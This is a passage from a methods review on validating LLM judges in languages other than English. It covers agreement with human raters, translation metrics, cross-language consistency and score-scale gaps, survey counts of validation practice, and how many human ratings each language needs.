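The newest evidence is on German law exams. In *BenGER*, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) had legal experts grade 45 answers, 15 by people working alone, 15 by people using AI and 15 by models. Each answer received three blind reviews. GPT-5.4-mini's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.76 with the reviewers' average, and its pass/fail decisions had a kappa of 0.60.

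The reviewers' average had a reliability of 0.84, which puts the ceiling for agreement at 0.92. The judge reached about 83% of that ceiling. Its average score was almost the same as the reviewers', so it did not score too high as GPT-4 had. In the earlier English-language legal studies, agreement ranged from a kappa of about 0.7 on narrow criteria to correlations below 0.35 on broad legal reasoning. The German result compares well with these, although the tasks differ too much for an exact comparison.

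Nagl and colleagues also ran the alternative annotator test with six judges. On human-written answers, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7 passed by beating three of the five reviewers. Each reviewer had graded only 7 to 21 of the answers, and the confidence interval for GPT-5.4-mini's winning rate ran from 15% to 95%. On model-written answers, GPT-5.4-mini beat no reviewer, and its correlation with their average fell to 0.64. There were only 15 such answers, so the lower correlation could be due to chance, but it matters because the judge in a benchmark for models has to grade model-written answers.

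### Translation

Translation researchers began checking automatic metrics against human ratings long before LLM judges existed, and they have developed detailed ways of collecting those ratings. At WMT in 2025, raters for most language pairs marked each error, labelled it minor or major, and gave the passage a score from 0 to 100. For English to Korean and Japanese to Chinese, raters also sorted the errors into categories, and the score was the sum of the penalties, with one point for each minor error and five for each major one.

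Translation ratings leave less room for taste than questions like "Is this answer helpful?", because the source text determines what the translation should mean. But agreement on single passages was modest. GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 ranked translation systems about equally well, but GPT-4.1 was 13 points better on single passages. Translation scores aren't directly comparable with scores for the other two tasks, because a 100-point scale produces fewer ties than a 7-point one.

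Alon Lavie, who helped run WMT's separate task on evaluation methods, gave a similar account on a podcast by the trade outlet Slator. He said LLM judges with reasoning abilities did best overall, ahead of older metrics trained on human ratings, but their results on single passages varied. He also said that different human evaluators miss different errors, so even detailed human ratings are an incomplete reference.

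Kocmi and colleagues found faults that their automatic ranking of translation systems had missed. When asked for Egyptian Arabic, models mostly wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety, and human scores dropped sharply. A fluent translation can therefore be in the wrong variety of a language. The automatic ranking combined two LLM judges with three trained metrics, so the error can't be attributed to the LLM judges alone. For Bhojpuri and Maasai, the lowest-resource languages in the test, the organisers used neither LLM judges nor trained metrics, because nobody had established that these were reliable in those languages. They returned to matching characters and words against a human translation.

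### Weak command of the language

An LLM judge may not be proficient enough in a language to evaluate texts in it. Larger models are usually more proficient, and *Exploring the Multilingual NLG Evaluation Abilities of LLM-Based Evaluators* (2025) reports that their scores correlate better with human ratings in almost every language and model family. But larger judges also do better in English, so this doesn't show that smaller judges do worse because they are less proficient in the language.

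Hercule's results suggest that skill at grading also affects agreement. Its base model, Llama 3.1 8B, probably knows less Telugu than GPT-4o, but after training on 100,000 machine-translated grading examples, Hercule agreed with Telugu raters better than GPT-4o did. *Exploring the Multilingual NLG Evaluation Abilities of LLM-Based Evaluators* also found that training a judge in one language generally improved its evaluations in all the languages tested, so some of the skill that judges lack is not specific to one language.

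The evidence that LLM judges have a weak command of some languages is stronger for judgments of how natural a text sounds. Doddapaneni and colleagues ran another test with answers that GPT-4o had written to deserve a particular score from 1 to 5. They had the answers translated from English and the translations corrected by hand, keeping the original mistakes. GPT-4o's weighted kappa with the intended scores was 0.64 in both Bengali and Hindi, and 0.66 in German, so it could evidently follow Bengali well enough to find faults in the content. GPT-4o did worse in Bengali only when it was compared with native speakers rating answers that models had written directly in Bengali, which can also contain awkward or incorrect language.

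The METAL results fit this explanation. In Bengali, GPT-4's F1 was 0.64 for task quality but 0.22 for acceptability. GPT-4 had also written the summaries it judged, and a model that writes unnatural Bengali is likely to overlook the same faults when it judges. Kocmi and colleagues' results are less clear. LLM judges did slightly worse on naturalness than on other qualities when they judged open-ended answers, but not when they judged summaries.

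### Script

Models process text as tokens, and some scripts need many more tokens than others. The news articles in METAL averaged 358 tokens in English, 519 in Swahili, 1,327 in Japanese and 4,162 in Bengali. Across the ten languages, the number of tokens has a rank correlation of 0.78 with the gap between human agreement and GPT-4's agreement on acceptability, but only 0.23 with the gap on task quality. However, the articles differed between languages, and languages with high token counts also tend to be those in which the model's developers had little text. The effect of the script therefore can't be separated from that of the model's weak command of the language using these figures.

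Some pairs of Indian languages help separate the effect of script from the effect of language. Hindi and Marathi share a script, yet GPT-4 agreed with people very well on pairwise comparisons in Hindi and poorly in Marathi. Hindi and Urdu use different scripts but have much the same grammar and everyday vocabulary, and GPT-4o reached 76% of the ceiling in Hindi and 79% in Urdu. These results suggest that script matters less than the language itself. Serbian would allow a cleaner test, because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters.

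Hada and colleagues (2023) shuffled 10% of the words in each text to see whether GPT-4 would lower its acceptability score. For texts written from a short prompt, it never did in Chinese or Japanese. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 may be less sensitive to shuffling in these languages, or that the languages have flexible word order. Flexibility is a doubtful explanation for Chinese, where word order is fairly strict. Neither language puts spaces between words, so a program that split the text at spaces would have had almost nothing to shuffle.

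### Cultural knowledge and the language of the prompt

Watts and colleagues attribute the lower agreement on cultural questions to GPT-4's limited knowledge of local culture. Their direct scores support this explanation. Kappa between GPT-4 and people was 0.13 lower on cultural questions than on health and finance questions, but kappa among people was only 0.02 lower. In pairwise comparison, kappa was 0.11 lower between GPT-4 and people and 0.07 lower among people, so much of GPT-4's drop there could come from questions on which people also disagree. Since the raters could look up local facts, a judge with web search might close part of the gap.

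There is little evidence on whether the language of the judge's instructions affects its agreement with human raters. Hada et al., Watts et al. and Doddapaneni et al. all wrote the instructions in English, even when the answers were in another language. Hada et al. did so because earlier research had found that models perform worse with instructions in other languages, but that research tested tasks other than grading. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* warns that verdicts can change with the language of the prompt. Such changes show that a judge is inconsistent, but not which verdict is closer to a native speaker's. To find out, researchers would have to run the same judge with instructions in each language and compare both sets of verdicts with the same human ratings.

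### Different raters in each language

Each language in these studies had its own raters, who may have used the scales differently from the raters for other languages. Close agreement among the raters for one language would not show whether they were all stricter or more lenient than the raters for another.

Human raters can be wrong even when they all agree. In a Hindi example from Hada and colleagues' METAL data, a summary claimed that a president had praised an incident he had condemned. One rater pointed this out and another called the summary very bad, yet all three gave it full marks for task quality. GPT-4 and PaLM 2 both gave it zero, and the F1 score counts those zeros as mistakes.

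Raters can also have different information from the judge. The raters who assessed summaries for Kocmi and colleagues didn't need to know all the languages of the original reviews, so they worked partly from machine translations into English.

A fairer comparison between languages would have the same bilingual raters score matching answers in both languages, with the same planted faults, such as those Doddapaneni and colleagues created. If the judge agreed with the raters in English but not in Bengali, differences between rater pools could not be the reason. Adding mistakes that exist only in one language, such as a wrong verb ending, would show whether the judge misses faults in the content or in the Bengali itself.

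## How judges in other languages are validated

When researchers use an LLM judge outside English, most of them compare it with human ratings or known answers somewhere, but not always in every language they use it for. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* searched the titles and abstracts of papers in the main archive of computational linguistics up to November 2025. Of 650 papers on LLM judges, 49 also contained a term such as "multilingual" or "low-resource". The researchers read those 49 and kept the 33 in which a model graded texts. (Two of the others had matched "LLM" only because they mentioned the linguist Fillmore.)

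The survey's notes on each paper give these totals.

| How the researchers checked the judge | Papers |
|---|---|
| Against human ratings or known answers, in every language | 15 |
| The same, in some of the languages | 3 |
| The same, in English only | 2 |
| The same, languages not stated | 3 |
| Only for agreement with itself | 2 |
| No check | 8 |

The survey's own notes don't support its conclusion that validation "is still mostly done for English only". The count of 15 papers is a little high, though, because it includes two that cover a single language and the study by Doddapaneni and colleagues, in which native speakers rated answers in only four of the six languages.

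The lack of validation matters most for languages with little training text. Three of the eight papers that did not check their judges evaluated text in such languages. One used GPT-4o as its only judge of Nepali and justified this by citing work on how many languages the model can handle. Another used a judge in 18 languages, including Telugu, Swahili and Yorùbá, and treated its preferences as the correct labels. The third had three models score answers in Yorùbá. None of the 33 papers covered an indigenous language of the Americas or the Pacific. The keyword search would have missed papers that name only a particular language, so these counts describe a sample of the field.

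### English evidence used for other languages

In one of two surveyed papers that relied on English evidence, Mendonca and colleagues (2024) built a judge of whether dialogue is coherent in English, French, German, Italian and Chinese. They compared its ratings with human ratings from an existing benchmark that was only in English, so nobody checked its ratings in the other four languages against a person's.

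Boughorbel and Hawasly (2023) translated MT-Bench into Arabic and used GPT-4 as the judge. As evidence that GPT-4 was reliable, they cited the 85% agreement with humans that Zheng and colleagues found in English. That figure is for pairwise comparisons, but the Arabic study had GPT-4 score answers one at a time, so the 85% wouldn't show how accurate the scores were even in English. They also grouped GPT-4's verdicts by score and had it summarise the reasons given in each group. This can show that the reasons are coherent, but not that an Arabic speaker would accept them.

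English results are more likely to carry over to some languages than to others. For instance, Hada and colleagues found that GPT-4 came much closer to human agreement in German than in Japanese.

### The same text in several languages

Researchers who have no human ratings can give a judge the same text in several languages and see whether its verdict changes. Fu and Liu (2025) did this with five models, five tasks and 25 languages in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*. They treated the judge's verdicts in each language as a separate rater's and calculated Fleiss' kappa. The abstract gives an average of about 0.3, but the kappas in the results average 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for scores from 1 to 5. Only GPT-4o, the most consistent judge, averages about 0.3.

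Even these low kappa values don't necessarily mean that the verdicts often changed between languages. Every answer in the test was the dataset's own reference answer, so the right verdict was always "correct", and kappa is hard to interpret when one label dominates. The last column below shows an estimate, calculated from the published figures, of how often a judge gave the same verdict in two languages.

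| Judge and task | Answers accepted | Fleiss' kappa | Same verdict in two languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, questions about a passage | 97.7% | 0.14 | 96% |
| GPT-4o, summaries | 65.6% | 0.54 | 79% |

GPT-3.5 has a much lower kappa, but it changed its verdict much less often. The test also contained no bad answers, so it couldn't measure whether a judge can recognise a mistake. A judge that accepted every answer in every language would have had perfect accuracy.

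### Why consistency is not agreement with people

Suppose a judge accepts or rejects 100 texts in two languages, and people give each text the same verdict in both.

| Judge's mistakes | Agreement with people in each language | Same verdict in both languages |
|---|---|---|
| The same 10 texts in both languages | 90% | 100% |
| 10 texts in one language, 10 others in the other | 90% | 80% |
| The same 40 texts in both languages | 60% | 100% |

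A judge can therefore be perfectly consistent and often wrong, or agree well with people and still be inconsistent. Consistency tests can't show that a judge is good, but they can reveal a bad one. If the right verdict is the same in both languages, a judge that changes its verdict must be wrong in at least one of them. A judge that does this on 20% of the texts must be wrong at least 10% of the time, averaged across the two languages.

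The right verdict can differ between languages. If a translator turns a natural English summary into awkward Bengali, Bengali readers should give it a lower score, and a judge that agrees with them will be inconsistent across the two languages. Fu and Liu assume that human raters would judge parallel texts alike, but they didn't test this.

*When Languages Disagree* (2026) reports one judge's consistency and accuracy on six datasets. The judge was most consistent on a set of exam questions, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.55, but it was right only 56% of the time. On a set of story endings, it was right 74% of the time, with a kappa of 0.24. The datasets differ in their mix of labels, which also affects kappa, but consistency was still a poor guide to where this judge was accurate.

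### Changing the prompt

*Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) tested nine kinds of prompt with four open models in 27 languages and included human ratings for comparison. Most of the texts were human-written references. The choice of judge explained 8.7% of the variance in scores, and the kind of prompt explained 1.2%. Another 5.6% came from prompts affecting the judges differently.

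Translating the instructions from English into the language of the text raised Gemma 3's average score by 0.83 points on a five-point scale and lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32. In Yorùbá, Aya Expanse's average fell by 2.16 points.

Mehrabi and colleagues compared LLM judges' scores with human ratings of translations in eleven African languages, using both English and translated instructions. Gemma's correlation with the human ratings was 0.41 with English instructions and 0.46 with translated ones, while Aya's fell from 0.33 to 0.22. So there's no single best language for the instructions, at least on this task. Native speakers had checked the translated instructions in only some languages, so poor wording may explain part of Aya's drop.

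The same data show that a prompt can give consistent scores across languages and still agree less well with human ratings. On translation tasks, average scores varied least between languages when the judge translated the text into English before grading it. On the African-language translations, this method's average correlation with human ratings was 0.27, compared with 0.40 when the prompt told the judge to act as a professional translator. Translating a clumsy sentence into English may remove the clumsiness before the judge can penalise it. Some of the translations also differed in quality between languages, so their scores should have varied.

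Mehrabi and colleagues had no human ratings of summaries, answers or mathematics in languages other than English, so their results on those tasks show how prompts change the scores, but not whether the changes bring the scores closer to human judgment.

### Items with known answers

A test with known answers can show whether a judge is right without new human ratings. *MM-Eval* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) has 4,981 pairs of answers in 18 languages, with the better answer in each pair marked. Some pairs test problems that an English benchmark can't contain. In one set, the worse answer has words from another language mixed into it. Another set has questions about rhymes, alphabetical order and words that sound alike.

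The researchers tested seven LLM judges and five reward models, which are trained to output a score for an answer. Their published overall accuracy scores average about 67%, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy in low-resource languages was 12.8% lower than in English on questions about language and 18.4% lower on safety.

Judges were more accurate on mathematics in low-resource languages. Son and colleagues think this is because a model wrote the wrong solutions, and its mistakes were more obvious in languages it handled poorly. A difference in accuracy between languages can therefore come from the test items rather than the judge.

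This problem also affects tests that damage good texts automatically. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) cut sentences, shuffled them, changed numbers, removed names or added repetition, then asked a small Qwen model to choose between the original and the damaged text. The model chose correctly 81.5% of the time in English, 83.5% in Hindi, 77.0% in Arabic and 66.0% in Swahili. But the damage probably wasn't equal across languages, because the program finds names partly by their capital letters, which Hindi and Arabic don't have. The 200 judgments in each language also came from only ten original texts, so they carry much less information than judgments on 200 different texts would.

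Checking judges against known answers also leaves out much of what human raters assess. Only one part of MM-Eval uses human preferences between chatbot answers, and its 444 pairs cover seven languages, none of them low-resource.

### Right order, wrong scale

A judge can pick the better answer in every language and still score more generously in some languages than in others. Suppose it gives a good answer 4 and a bad answer 2 in English, but 5 and 3 in Hindi. With a pass mark of 3, the bad answer fails in English but passes in Hindi.

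In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) found this pattern with parallel pairs of answers in 23 languages. Four LLM judges and four reward models tended to give higher scores in languages with less text online. On the LLM judges' five-point scale, average scores for the same content differed by up to about half a point between languages. One reward model chose the better answer in 93% of English safety pairs and 87% of Ukrainian ones. With one pass mark for all languages, it accepted 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. For GPT-4.1-mini, the largest gap between languages was 14 to 20 points, depending on the type of question.

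Zhou and colleagues say professionals translated the benchmark, while Son and colleagues say it was machine-translated. Bad translations should have lowered the scores, so if the translations were bad, the higher scores in low-resource languages are more surprising.

Son and colleagues found a somewhat different pattern in 122 languages. They asked judges to score reading tests, some intact and some with the passages, questions and answers mixed up. In languages with less available text, intact tests scored lower and mixed-up ones scored higher. The judge Prometheus 2 gave one intact test 5 in English but 1 in Malayalam, where it called the question unrelated to the passage. It gave a mixed-up test 1 in English but 5 in Amharic. Both studies could be right if scores for bad answers rise more than scores for good ones fall.

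The English scores may be too strict or the Ukrainian ones too lenient, and neither study can establish which. Finding out requires people who read both languages.

### Agreement between judges

Some researchers use several LLM judges and treat their agreement as validation. In *Magis-Bench*, Pires, Bonás and colleagues (2026) had four LLM judges mark 23 models' answers to Brazilian exams for would-be magistrates. The judges' rankings of the models had a Kendall's W of 0.984, where 1 means identical rankings. The researchers say this validates the method, but acknowledge that judges can agree and still be wrong, and recommend checking a sample with human graders.

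The models' average scores ranged from below 2 out of 10 for small open models to nearly 7 for one model, so much of the ranking was easy. The judges may also share biases.

Pires and colleagues tested their judges by giving a model the official marking scheme and having it write answers to all 74 questions. The judges gave these answers 9.96 out of 10 on average, so they can evidently recognise an answer that follows the scheme closely. Most real answers are only partly right, and the study doesn't show whether a Brazilian examiner would give those answers the same marks as the judges.

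### How many human ratings each language needs

If a judge agrees with people on 80% of n texts, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / n)

For 80% agreement on 100 texts, the margin of error is 7.8 percentage points, so the true figure could easily be anywhere from 72% to 88%. Comparing two languages requires more texts, because both figures are uncertain. The last column shows the margin of error for the difference between 85% agreement in one language and 75% in another.

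| Texts per language | Margin around 80% | Margin around a 10-point difference |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±11.1 points | ±15.6 points |
| 100 | ±7.8 | ±11.0 |
| 200 | ±5.5 | ±7.8 |
| 400 | ±3.9 | ±5.5 |

The ten-point gap is not statistically significant with 100 texts per language (p = 0.08), but it is with 200 (p = 0.01). Even with 200, a study would fail to detect a true ten-point gap about 30% of the time, because the measured gap varies from sample to sample. Reducing that risk to 20% takes about 250 texts per language, or about 1,000 for a five-point gap.

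Using the same texts in both languages can reduce these numbers. Suppose the judge agrees with people on 70 of 100 texts in both languages, on 15 only in English, on 5 only in the other language, and on 10 in neither. Agreement is again 85% and 75%. The comparison depends on the 20 texts where the results differ, and a split of 15 to 5 is just significant (p = 0.04 on an exact test). But translated texts may not contain the mistakes models make when they write directly in the other language.

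### The survey's recommendations and their cost

The survey makes four main recommendations:

- Validate the judge in every language where it will be used.
- Have people rate at least a small part of the data in each language, report the statistical uncertainty, and describe the raters' language skills and expertise.
- Check whether an older metric would do as well, and use it alongside the judge where reference texts exist.
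- Consider culture and subject matter as well as language, since a judge may write a language well and know little about the people who speak it.

A checklist for authors and reviewers also includes whether a study used more than one judge. In 15 of the 33 papers, all the judges came from one model family, and 10 papers used only GPT models. Adding a judge from another company is cheap, but that judge can't replace a native speaker.

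Human ratings are affordable in many languages. If a rater needs three minutes per text, three raters can each assess 200 texts in a combined 30 hours. Ten languages would take 300 hours, which is a lot for a small research group but not for a company that sells a chatbot in all ten. For a language such as Maasai, finding three qualified people may be harder than paying them. Fifty texts would then be a reasonable start, enough to identify a judge that agrees with people only half the time, though too few to distinguish 85% agreement from 75%.

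Older metrics also need speakers, who are in short supply, to write the reference texts. Those texts can be reused for every later system, though, and a metric such as chrF, which compares short sequences of characters, can detect an answer in the wrong variety of a language. Researchers can also reuse human ratings to test a new judge on the same texts, or use a random sample of the ratings to correct a judge's average, as described earlier.

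That correction saves more human ratings when the judge agrees more closely with human raters. In the study by Doddapaneni and colleagues, GPT-4o's correlation with native speakers was 0.67 in Urdu and 0.37 in Bengali. By the formula given earlier, 100 human ratings combined with such a judge would be equivalent to about 181 human ratings alone in Urdu but only 116 in Bengali. When a study has just a few hundred Bengali answers to grade, raters' time may be better spent grading them directly than validating the judge.
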